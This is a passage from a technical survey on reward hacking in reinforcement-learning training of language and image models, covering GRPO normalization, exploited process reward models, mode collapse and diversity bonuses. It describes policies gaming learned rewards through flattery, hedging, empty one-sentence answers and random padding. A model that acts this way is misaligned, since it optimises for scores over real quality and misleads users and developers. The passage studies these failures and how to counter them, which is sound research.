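This problem gets worse as training succeeds. Suppose that, within a group, true rewards have a variance of 1 and the reward model's errors have a variance of 0.25. True quality then accounts for 80% of the variation in scores. Once the policy's responses are about equally good, the variance of the true rewards might fall to 0.01 while that of the errors stays the same. True quality would then account for only 4% of the variation, yet the advantages would be as large as before. Without the division by the standard deviation, the typical advantage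 would have shrunk from 1.12 to 0.51. Huang and colleagues warn that when noise exceeds the true differences, GRPO may reinforce some responses at random and suppress others.

Random errors would largely cancel out over many prompts, but a weak and consistent preference, such as one for a particular opening word, would not. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) describes a case where developers deliberately add a small bonus to the main reward. The main reward is +1 or −1, and the bonus changes it by at most 0.05, so a response with a main reward of −1 can never outscore one with +1. But when every response in a group earns +1, only the bonus varies, and normalizing the rewards within the group scales it up to full-sized advantages. The same would happen to a small bonus for diversity.

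When rewards only mark answers as right or wrong, a group of equally good answers produces no update. *PAPO* (2026) reports that during one such run, the share of responses with an advantage of zero rose from about 40% to 69%, while accuracy levelled off. The paper rightly treats this as a loss of training signal. But a reward model hardly ever gives two different responses exactly the same score, so it would keep changing the policy even when the responses were equally good.

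Viswanathan and colleagues measured how often reward models score equally good answers differently, using prompts with several acceptable answers, such as a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, scores Novak Djokovic at −1.3, Barbora Strýcová at −1.7, Hsieh Su-wei at −8.2 and Juan Sebastián Cabal at −15.4, although all four won titles that year. In a GRPO group of these four responses, the advantages would be +0.93, +0.86, −0.27 and −1.52. This would train the policy to stop naming Cabal, making its answers less varied but no more accurate.

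Four leading reward models scored good answers clearly above bad ones in 93% to 99% of pairs, but gave equally good answers nearly equal scores (within a tenth of the normalised range of scores for that prompt) in only 35% to 45% of pairs. The usual accuracy tests measure the first ability but barely measure the second. Even a reward model that always ranks a better answer above a worse one can give equally good answers clearly different scores. If its errors are spread evenly over a range as wide as one step in true quality, the scores will differ by more than a tenth of a step in 81% of equally good pairs.

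As a remedy, Viswanathan and colleagues group responses whose scores are probably equivalent and give each group a whole-number reward. They judge equivalence by scoring each response several times with small random parts of the reward model switched off and measuring how much the score changes. When the reward model had the planted hedging preference, the policy trained on these coarser rewards still hedged somewhat but kept its ability to follow instructions. With four ordinary reward models, the coarser rewards beat the original scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and were never significantly worse. All of these policies started from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

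Leaving out the division is easier. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this because the division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts, where most scores are alike. Sun and colleagues leave it out and also shrink small advantages more than large ones. On GenEval, a benchmark for image generation, one of their models scored 0.67, compared with 0.54 under the usual method. They also normalised advantages across the whole batch, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from leaving out the division.

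*Pref-GRPO* (2025) changes the reward instead. It replaces each image's score with the share of other images in its group that it beats. With the same reward model, this greatly reduced a drift towards dark images. A likely reason is that an image gains nothing from an even higher score once it has beaten the rest of its group. Smaller amplification can't explain the result if a higher score always counts as a win. Four evenly spaced scores then become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 whatever the spacing, and after division by the group's standard deviation the advantages are again ±0.447 and ±1.342.

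Over-fitting can happen without the division. Baldo and colleagues left it out, and their policy still wrote "galactic" into nearly every story. Leaving it out would not help Cabal either, because his raw score is 8.75 below his group's average. The division makes a reward model's small errors count for more, but large errors cause problems even without it.

### Reward without accuracy

A process reward model scores the individual steps of a solution instead of the whole response. This should in principle make the reward harder to exploit, because a policy cannot earn it just by guessing the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with these scores as the only reward. They used two process reward models and problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest.

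The first, from Skywork, estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed. The policy's reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but its accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The second, from Qwen, looks for the first wrong step, so a solution's reward is the score of its worst step. The reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had collapsed to a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, which scored perfectly because it contained no mathematics and so no wrong steps.

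To find out what the Skywork model had been rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues took the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 contest and had them rephrased without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |
| Trained policy, as written | 0.641 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the total gain of 0.395, so Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the gain to style and the rest to content. Because accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero, the Skywork model was probably also rewarding something in the content other than correctness, such as elaborate but flawed reasoning.

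The problems were far too hard for this policy. It rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce, so exploits were almost the only way to raise the reward. With a stronger policy or easier problems, a larger share of the apparent progress might have been real.

### Which errors depend on a narrowing policy

Keeping responses varied can directly prevent over-fitting only when it depends on the policy converging on one kind of response. The collapse under the Qwen model is the clearest case. A reward for differing from other responses in the group would have reduced the total reward for repeating the single sentence, unless the policy learned to reword it. The "Okay" and goblin habits are similar, because most of the harm comes from repetition.

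A policy can extrapolate without its responses becoming less varied. For example, it can write 800-word answers that are all too long but differ in every other way. It can also add apologies and hedging words to responses that otherwise have nothing in common. Variety helps against these exploits only if the measure of difference captures the exploited feature, and a developer who could name that feature could also penalise it directly.

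Whether response diversity helps against selection on noise depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a policy chooses evenly among the ten highest-scoring of 100 responses instead of always giving the highest-scoring one. If the errors are normal with the same variance as the true reward, the true gain drops from 1.8 to 1.2. The proxy gain drops in the same proportion, so half of it is still illusory, and the policy has lost true reward without any benefit. With the rare 100-point errors and 1,000 responses, choosing evenly among the top ten raises the true gain from 1.4 to about 2.4, because on average only one of the ten owes its place to such an error.

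Training amplifies a reward model's errors most when the responses in a group are about equally good, even if they vary in other ways. If some answers are better than others, the reward model has real differences to detect. When responses differ only in wording, or in which Wimbledon champion they name, it has more chances to rank one above another when they are equally good.

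## Why reward-trained policies lose variety, and whether that causes the over-fitting

Diversity is usually proposed as a remedy because over-fitted policies produce repetitive outputs. *GARDO* (2025), a training method for image generators, treats reduced diversity as a significant consequence of reward hacking and gives larger updates to good images that look unlike the rest of their group. But a policy can also lose variety for reasons unrelated to errors in the reward, in which case restoring variety might not reduce the over-fitting.

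### How maximising reward favours one response

A policy's expected reward is the average of its responses' rewards, weighted by their probabilities. This average can't exceed the highest reward, so no policy does better than one that always gives the highest-scoring response. If two responses tie for the highest score, any split of probability between them gives the same expected reward, but training still tends to favour one of them.

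Suppose a policy gives two correct responses with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, and a wrong one with probability 0.1. Correct responses earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0. The expected reward is 0.9, so both correct responses have an advantage of 0.1. In the simplest kind of policy, each response has one adjustable number, its logit, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that number. The policy gradient then changes each logit in proportion to

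probability × advantage.

This is 0.06 for the first correct response and 0.03 for the second. The first gets twice as large an update for the same reward because the policy samples it twice as often. The table shows exact training with these updates.

| First correct response | Second correct response | Wrong response | Ratio of the correct two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2 to 1 |
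| 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 10 to 1 |

Between the last two rows the expected reward rises by less than 0.01, but the ratio more than doubles. With unlimited training, the first response's probability would approach 1.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives this feedback loop in general form and tests it on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A policy that chose evenly among all the paths would reach the first destination 83% of the time. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both destinations early in training, but ended up going to the first nearly 100% of the time.

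They saw similar narrowing in language models on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers. In one puzzle, the model has to propose three-dimensional structures that match a view from above. A model trained with GRPO found 31.6% of the valid structures. When they divided each reward by how often its answer appeared in the group, the figure rose to 90.0%.

Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling the collapse inevitable. If all of a policy's responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and exact training doesn't change the policy. The drift in the example happens while training is still moving probability away from the wrong response.

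### What a KL penalty preserves

In the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β, dividing one response's probability by another's cancels the rescaling:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

Suppose responses A and B are equally likely under the reference policy and A's reward is 0.1 higher. The optimal policy favours A by about 2.7 to 1 when the KL penalty weight β is 0.1, by about 22,000 to 1 when β is 0.01, and by more than 10^43 to 1 when β is 0.001. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe β = 0.001 as commonly used. They conclude that lost diversity is often a result of optimizing the objective, rather than a failure of the training algorithm. An entropy bonus used instead of the KL penalty has the same problem.

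*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that the best policy gives every response some probability, and infers that the policy cannot collapse. This is true only in the sense that no response has zero probability. At odds of 22,000 to 1, a user would almost never see the less likely response.

Learned reward models often leave such gaps between equally good answers. For example, Skywork V1 scores the Wimbledon champion Djokovic 0.4 higher than Strýcová, who is also a Wimbledon champion. If the reference policy named them equally often, the best policy at β = 0.1 would name Djokovic 55 times as often as Strýcová.

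When two responses have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy at any β. The two correct responses in the earlier example would stay at 2 to 1. The rarer one would need an extra reward of β ln 2, about 0.07 at β = 0.1, to become equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues turned this into a training method that raises the rewards of good but rare responses enough to make all good responses equally likely.

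The ratio is preserved at the end of training, but the feedback loop can still distort it along the way. With a penalty of β = 0.1 added to the example, the ratio starts to fall back before it reaches 3 to 1. With β = 0.001, it passes 10 to 1 first and then returns very slowly, so a real run might well stop while one response still dominates.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues fits this account. They trained a language model to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. Across a range of penalty weights, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already produced more often. The runs that settled on 2 cannot have reached the best policy, which would still produce 1 more often than 2.

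In practice, training may not even optimise towards that policy. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual way of adding the KL penalty in GRPO gives a biased gradient, so training does not optimise the intended objective. Another variant of the penalty has a gradient that averages exactly zero, so on average it does not restrain the policy.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) instead attributes the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. The standard version averages over the trained policy's own responses, so it penalises the loss of other responses only weakly. The alternative averages over the reference policy's responses. GX-Chen and colleagues show that in this version too, equally rewarded responses keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. The change would therefore not by itself make a rare correct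 answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward.

### Variety lost before reinforcement learning

Training stages other than reinforcement learning also reduce the variety of a model's answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured diversity in successive versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They compared the meanings of 16 answers to each prompt, on 15 tasks. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

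| Version | Imitating examples | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

The Think model lost most of its variety by imitating reasoning examples from just two other models. That stage used no reward, so reward over-fitting can't have caused this loss. Averages can hide large losses on single tasks, though. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the Instruct model lost 37% of the base model's diversity during reinforcement learning.

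Older evidence from preference training points more directly to reinforcement learning. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared a summarisation model before and after RLHF, sampling 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. RLHF made summaries of the same post much more alike in wording and meaning, although a third measure, based on whether summaries contradicted each other, hardly changed. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. This did not happen when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the original model, so using a reward model does not by itself produce a uniform style.

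Kirk and colleagues also found that a stronger KL penalty lowered diversity further, even though it should have kept the policy closer to its more varied starting point. The formula for the best policy does not predict this, which is another sign that the formula does not fully describe real training runs.

### Three readings of the link

Loss of variety could be a cause of over-fitting, a symptom of it, or a separate effect of the same training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* supports the last two readings. It lists mode collapse in image generators as a manifestation of reward hacking, but also calls it a structural tendency of reward maximisation.

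Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the loss of variety is a symptom of bias in the reward model. Their reward model over-valued smooth, glossy images, and they noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered such an image's score. So they learned a general adjustment to the reward model's internal representation of prompts and trained an image generator on the corrected scores. Its images were more varied than those from competing methods, and human judges preferred them, although the training included no bonus for diversity.

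This is good evidence that a biased reward can cause narrowing. But the diversity benchmark uses 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, styles, layouts and lighting. A generator that makes everything glossy fails this test because it ignores instructions, which already lowers the true reward. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the variety of responses to a single prompt.

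Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, favour the view that narrowing is a separate effect. They argue that image generators lose diversity because reinforcement learning keeps concentrating probability on high-reward images, and not only because rewards are imperfect. They add that the KL penalty acts only on images the policy still samples. Once the policy stops producing some kind of image, the penalty does nothing to bring it back.

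Narrowing could contribute to over-fitting by leaving training few chances to reinforce good responses. If a good response's probability falls to 0.001, a group of 16 samples includes it only 1.6% of the time. But sampling it more often helps only if the reward model scores it above the exploit. Otherwise, each appearance gives training another opportunity to make it less likely. More variety can therefore move a policy off a second-best response, but not off the one the reward model scores highest. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, for example, a process reward model gave a perfect score to one empty sentence, so no other response could score higher.

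### Narrowing without over-fitting

If narrowing were only a symptom of over-fitting, it should disappear when the reward is accurate. The reward is close to accurate for mathematics problems with checkable answers. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on such problems for 20 passes through the data, then tested it on two harder collections. The average results were:

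| | After 5 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| At least one correct in 256 attempts (pass@256) | 75.2% | 70.6% |

The model's accuracy did not fall, but it failed all 256 attempts on more problems. The researchers attribute this to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight sampled answers is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which makes the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above its level before training.

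Some of the variety that training removes is worthless. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) classes moving probability from failed to successful answers as learning, and uses the term "collapse" only for a loss of variety among valid solutions. It measures that variety by an effective number, which is e raised to the entropy of the policy's distribution over valid solutions. For the two correct responses in the earlier example, the effective number is 1.89 when their probabilities are in the ratio 2 to 1, and it falls to 1.36 when the ratio reaches 10 to 1.

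Karouzos and colleagues separated these effects in their data. On IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the lost diversity was also missing among the correct answers, so most of the loss was real narrowing. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, this share was only 38%, so most of the loss came from removing mistakes. How much of a drop in overall diversity is harmless can therefore depend on the task.

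Even checkable rewards can be wrong, because a program that checks only the final answer accepts bad reasoning that happens to end correctly. The rewards in the game of outputting 1 or 2 and the grid with two destinations can't make this error, yet policies narrowed there too. These results suggest that narrowing is an effect of training separate from over-fitting.

Training on a learned reward model can also make a policy's responses less varied while their quality improves. With GPT-4 as judge, Kirk and colleagues' less varied summaries beat human-written ones more often than the more varied summaries did. In the Wimbledon example, naming only Djokovic would raise the proxy reward without changing accuracy. This is the stalling kind of over-fitting, and the loss of variety is a symptom of the reward model's error, but a user who wants one correct name loses nothing.

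### Over-fitting without narrowing

The formula for the best policy also allows over-fitting with little loss of variety. Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly among ten stories and adds a stock phrase to each 1% of the time. The reward model gives all the stories the same score but adds a point for the phrase, which readers dislike. At β = 0.1, the best policy still chooses evenly among the ten stories, but 99.6% of its responses contain the phrase. Its entropy falls only from 2.36 to 2.33.

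Real policies can behave similarly. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* describes a model that gave a correct answer and then added random text to look different from its other responses. Such cases show that a policy can over-fit without narrowing. They also show why counting different words can mislead. In Karouzos and colleagues' creative-writing test, the Think model's lexical diversity score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

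Losing variety could still worsen over-fitting in some runs, for instance by amplifying small errors in the reward model. The two often appear together, but this is weak evidence for such an effect, because the same optimisation produces both.

### What an intervention would have to show

To show that narrowing contributes to over-fitting, researchers would have to increase variety while keeping the reward model the same, and then find a higher true reward on an independent measure. Higher entropy alone is not enough. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compared several training methods on reasoning tasks, and two diversity methods raised entropy substantially without necessarily improving the models' reasoning.

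The comparison also has to account for how far each method has optimised the proxy. A diversity term usually slows the rise in proxy reward, so a policy trained with it may over-fit less at a given step only because it has optimised the proxy less. Gao and colleagues found that their KL penalty worked much like early stopping. To show that it does more than this, a diversity method should achieve higher true reward than ordinary training at the same proxy reward, and its best true reward should exceed the best that ordinary training reaches at any point.

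An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues on open-ended chat comes close to such a test. They compared a standard algorithm similar to GRPO with their method for equalising good responses, in the version that averages the KL penalty over the reference policy's responses.

| | Base model | Standard training | Equalised good responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 10.94 | 15.56 | 15.33 |
| Score from a separate reward model | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.60 |
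| Distinct kinds of response | 4.01 | 3.88 | 4.62 |
| Diversity of meaning | 0.220 | 0.192 | 0.193 |

The two policies had nearly the same proxy reward, but the one trained with equalised rewards scored 0.32 higher on a reward model that neither had trained on, a difference about twice its standard error. It also gave more distinct kinds of response, although the diversity of meaning was the same. The second reward model may share the first one's biases, and the experiment does not show whether longer training would have made either policy worse.

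## What counts as response diversity and how training rewards it

GX-Chen and colleagues' method produced more distinct kinds of chat response than ordinary training did but hardly changed the diversity of meaning, so whether it made responses more varied depends on the measure. The choice of measure matters even more when the measure becomes part of the reward, because training then favours whatever raises it most easily.

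To see how the measures differ, suppose someone asks a policy whether their business plan is any good. The reward model over-values flattery, so the policy has learned to praise the writer's vision and say nothing about the plan. It has a hundred wordings for this non-answer and uses them equally often.

### Measures of wording

Token entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) defines it at position t as

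H_t = −Σ π(v | x, y_<t) ln π(v | x, y_<t),

where x is the prompt, y_<t is the response so far and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Adding these values along each response and averaging over responses gives the entropy of the policy's distribution over whole responses. For a hundred equally likely responses this is ln 100 ≈ 4.61, whether they are paraphrases of one non-answer or a hundred different assessments of the plan. *DyJR* (2026) makes the same objection for reasoning tasks, where token entropy cannot tell a different approach from a change of wording.

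Entropy still indicates diversity in some models. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that higher entropy per token correlated with greater diversity of meaning, and that fine-tuning nearly tripled the strength of the correlation. But a correlation found by sampling from models may not hold once training rewards entropy directly.

Another common measure is the number of distinct n-grams (sequences of n words) in a set of responses, divided by the total number of n-grams. "You have asked a truly brilliant question" and "What a superb thing to wonder about" have no two-word sequence in common, so they get the maximum score for n = 2. A hundred paraphrases can score nearly as well if their wording varies enough. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) tested this on sets of responses that crowdworkers wrote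 with varied wording, some with varied content and some without. Both kinds of set scored near the maximum on the n-gram measures.

### Measures of meaning

Other measures use an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate network computes to represent a response's meaning. The distance between two responses is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so it is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Diversity is then the average distance between all pairs of responses, or the average distance from each response to its nearest neighbour.

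Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, compared such measures on sets of four sentences that had to use the same few words. They replaced some sentences with paraphrases and also had language models write grammatical nonsense. The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100, for the sets that GPT-4-turbo produced.

| Measure | Four different sentences | Two sentences, each with a paraphrase | One sentence with two paraphrases, plus another | Nonsense |
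|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct four-word sequences | 93.0 | 90.9 | 89.9 | 90.3 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 26.8 | 20.0 | 17.5 | 42.0 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 20.1 | 3.1 | 9.5 | 35.2 |

Paraphrasing hardly changed the word-sequence score, but it cut the nearest-neighbour distance by 85% when every sentence in the set had a paraphrase. The distance was larger when the set contained three versions of one sentence and one different sentence, because the different sentence had no close neighbour.

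Mean pairwise distance can reward a few tight clumps. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives the example of 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. Putting four in each corner gives a mean distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while an even grid scores 0.71. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* found the same clumping in a policy that recommended cities to visit. With mean pairwise distance as the bonus, 85 of 100 recommendations were for New Orleans or Asheville.

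Nearest-neighbour distance has the opposite weakness. In another of Mironov and Prokhorenkova's examples, eight different points that each occur twice score zero, while 15 identical points and one outlier score 0.1. A policy that gave eight good answers twice each would score as less diverse than one that gave the same answer 15 times out of 16.

Counting semantic clusters avoids both problems. A classifier groups responses that mean the same thing, and the measure is the number of groups. But the count ignores how often each kind of response occurs. A sample of 100 responses has five clusters if 96 are flattering and the other four are different assessments, and also if five kinds of response appear 20 times each. The classifier also makes mistakes. The one Li and colleagues trained for open-ended prompts matched human judgements on 78% of held-out pairs.

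The determinant measure is the determinant of a similarity matrix L, whose entry in row i and column j is the similarity of responses i and j. For two responses with similarity s, it is 1 − s². More generally, it is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span. It is zero if any response's embedding is a weighted sum of the others, as when two responses are identical. Mironov and Prokhorenkova found that the determinant can increase when two items become more similar. In one set of three items, raising the similarity of two of them from 0.2 to 0.3 increased the determinant from 0.278 to 0.312.

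They proposed that a good measure should rise when any distance grows, fall when a copy replaces a distinct item, and change smoothly. None of the existing measures they examined met all three conditions. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, have since devised one that does for points in ordinary (Euclidean) space. It places a bump of volume 1 around each point and measures the volume that the bumps cover together. For two points a distance r apart, this is

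1 + r / √(r² + 4σ²),

which rises from 1 for identical points towards 2 for distant ones. The user still has to choose σ, which sets how far apart two responses must be to count as different.

In the thought experiment, paraphrases are 0.03 apart and different answers are 0.27 apart, as in Zhang and colleagues' data. The middle column of the next table is for a policy that alternates between flattery and an apology, with 50 wordings of each.

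| Measure | 100 wordings of flattery | 50 of flattery, 50 of an apology | 100 different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over responses | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Distinct word sequences | can be high | can be high | can be high |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Semantic clusters | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Logarithm of determinant, with 1 added along the diagonal | 7.5 | 9.9 | 28.0 |

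Without the added 1, the determinant for the paraphrases would be about 10^−149. The measures of wording can rate the paraphrased flattery as highly diverse even though the measures of meaning show that it is repetitive. Mean pairwise distance is easy to raise, though, because adding a second exploit brings it more than halfway to the score of a hundred different answers.

### Separating exploits from sound answers

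The scores would be the same whether the hundred different answers in the last column were all sound or were a hundred different exploits. Zhang and colleagues' nonsense sentences had higher mean and nearest-neighbour distances than their sensible ones, and they conclude that nobody should evaluate diversity without also considering quality.

A diversity measure can discourage an exploit only if it places responses that use the exploit close together and sound answers further from them. A general-purpose embedding may not do this. It may count two flattering replies as different because one praises the pricing and the other praises the logo, although both exploit the same error in the learned reward. It may also count two sound assessments as alike because both discuss cash flow.

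Even a diversity measure that groups responses correctly does not show which group exploits the learned reward. A diversity bonus moves the policy away from the responses it currently produces most often. This helps when the exploit is common, but favours the exploit when it is rare and most responses are sound.

### The entropy bonus

The simplest method adds average token entropy to the training objective:

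objective = expected reward + λ × average H_t,

where λ sets the strength of the bonus. The gradient of the entropy term makes the next-token distribution more even at every position, including positions where only one continuation makes sense.

A policy can easily raise its entropy by producing nonsense. Suppose the next token is certain at every position of a 500-token response, and the policy then moves 1% of its probability at each position to random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. This adds about 0.17 nats per token, or 86 over the whole response, whereas choosing among a hundred equally likely wordings adds only 4.6. More than 99% of responses would then contain at least one random token. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model trained with a strong entropy bonus went from writing coherent solutions to producing largely meaningless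 text, with high entropy at nearly every token.

Some researchers therefore apply the entropy bonus selectively. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), entropy is higher at tokens that plan or change the direction of a solution than at tokens that carry out a step, so a uniform bonus is inefficient. One method increases the advantage only at high-entropy positions. This makes nonsense less likely, but a policy can still use those positions to choose between flattering openings.

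### Bonuses within a group: DARLING and GARDO

Li and colleagues' method, Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING), changes the reward in GRPO. It first samples a group of responses and sorts them into semantic clusters. Each response's diversity is the share of the other responses that belong to different clusters. In a group of four jokes about programming, for example, two rely on the double meaning of "bug" and the others are unlike any of the rest. The two "bug" jokes have a diversity of 2/3 and the others have 1. The reward and advantage are then

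new reward = reward-model score × diversity

advantage = new reward − group mean of the new rewards.

For image generators, *GARDO* computes the ordinary advantage first and then adjusts only the positive ones:

new advantage = advantage × nearest-neighbour distance, if the advantage is positive

new advantage = advantage, otherwise.

An image that scores below average therefore cannot gain by looking unusual. The paper describes the adjustment as amplifying the advantage of good images, but the printed formula usually shrinks it, because cosine distances between similar images are well below 1. Even the average distance between pairs of the starting model's images was only about 0.22.

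The next example applies both rules to five answers about the business plan. Three paraphrase the flattery, one is a sound critique and one is off topic. To make the rules comparable, neither calculation divides by the group's standard deviation, a step *GARDO* also recommends leaving out.

| | Flattery (each of three) | Critique | Off-topic reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | 3 | 2 | 1 |
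| Ordinary advantage | +0.60 | −0.40 | −1.40 |
| Share of others that differ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| DARLING reward | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| DARLING advantage | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| GARDO advantage | +0.02 | −0.40 | −1.40 |

Ordinary training reinforces the flattery and discourages the critique. DARLING reinforces the critique, although the reward model scores it lower than the flattery. GARDO barely reinforces the flattery but still discourages the critique.

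If we treat the three paraphrases as one response with its own logit and assume the policy's probabilities match the sample, a single policy-gradient update with a step size of 1 gives these results.

| Probability | Flattery | Critique | Off-topic reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Ordinary training | 71.9% | 15.4% | 12.6% |
| DARLING | 59.9% | 22.1% | 18.1% |
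| GARDO | 67.5% | 17.9% | 14.6% |

Flattery becomes more likely under GARDO even though its own advantage is almost zero. The rule shrinks positive advantages but leaves negative ones at full size, so the critique and the off-topic reply lose probability, some of which moves to flattery. In this example, GARDO's diversity term slows the spread of the exploit but doesn't stop it. The full method also applies a KL penalty to images whose scores look suspiciously high compared with those from other reward models.

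DARLING would eventually settle on a mixture of flattery and the critique, whereas ordinary training would end with flattery alone. With large groups, a response's average diversity is 1 minus the probability of its kind. Flattery and the critique therefore receive the same reward when flattery has a probability of 60% and the critique 40%, since 3 × 0.4 = 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The off-topic reply disappears because it can get at most 1.

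If the three similar responses were sound answers and the response scoring 2 were an exploit, the arithmetic would be the same, and DARLING would reinforce the exploit. GARDO would not, because it never turns a negative advantage into a positive one. The mechanism that lets DARLING rescue a sound answer the reward model undervalues can therefore also promote an exploit the reward model ranked below sound answers.

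DARLING's multiplication also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. Adding 10 to every score in the example would change the DARLING rewards to 6.5, 12 and 11, and the off-topic reply's advantage from −0.5 to +2.5. With negative scores, being different would lower a response's reward. Li and colleagues preferred multiplication because adding two rewards on different scales requires choosing how to weight them. They also tested standardising the score and the diversity before adding them, which removes the dependence on the zero point and gave similar results on most measures. GARDO does not depend on the zero point, because subtracting the group mean cancels any constant added to the scores.

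### Diverse preference pairs

Diversity can also enter through the choice of training examples. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, adapt direct preference optimization by changing which comparisons the policy learns from. Ordinarily, developers choose the highest-scoring response and reject the lowest-scoring one. The new method works as follows:

1. Sample a pool of responses to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
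2. Put responses close to the highest score in one set and those close to the lowest in another. A threshold ρ, a percentage of the range between the two scores, defines "close".
3. Choose the most diverse response from the high-scoring set and reject the least diverse one from the low-scoring set.

Training then minimises the usual loss for the chosen response y_c and the rejected response y_r:

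loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(y_c) / π_ref(y_c)] − β ln[π(y_r) / π_ref(y_r)]).

This makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and β controls how far the policy moves from the reference policy. At ρ = 0 the method is the same as ordinary selection, and at ρ = 50% every response belongs to at least one set.

In the business-plan group, the scores range from 1 to 3. At ρ = 25%, only the flattery scores high enough to be chosen, so it is paired against the off-topic reply and training reinforces the exploit. At ρ = 50%, the critique just qualifies, and it becomes the chosen response if it counts as different under the diversity measure. The method can therefore promote a sound alternative to a top-scoring exploit, but it never directly penalises the exploit, because rejected responses come from the lower half of the range.

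Lanchantin and colleagues tried three ways of judging a response's diversity: how improbable it is under the policy, how rare its words are, and how another language model rates it. A weakness of the first is that it depends on wording as well as content. Suppose the policy gives flattery 95% of the time, spread evenly over a hundred wordings, so that each wording has a probability of just under 1%. A critique that the policy gives 5% of the time, always in the same words, is more probable than any one of those wordings, so the method would count it as less diverse even though its content is much rarer.

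### The determinant objective

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* scores a whole group of k responses at once. Its objective is the average value of

sum of the k rewards + α ln det(L) − β × KL divergence,

where α sets the weight of diversity. In geometric terms, diversity depends on the directions of the embeddings, and a higher reward acts like a longer embedding. The objective therefore favours sets of responses that both score well and point in different directions.

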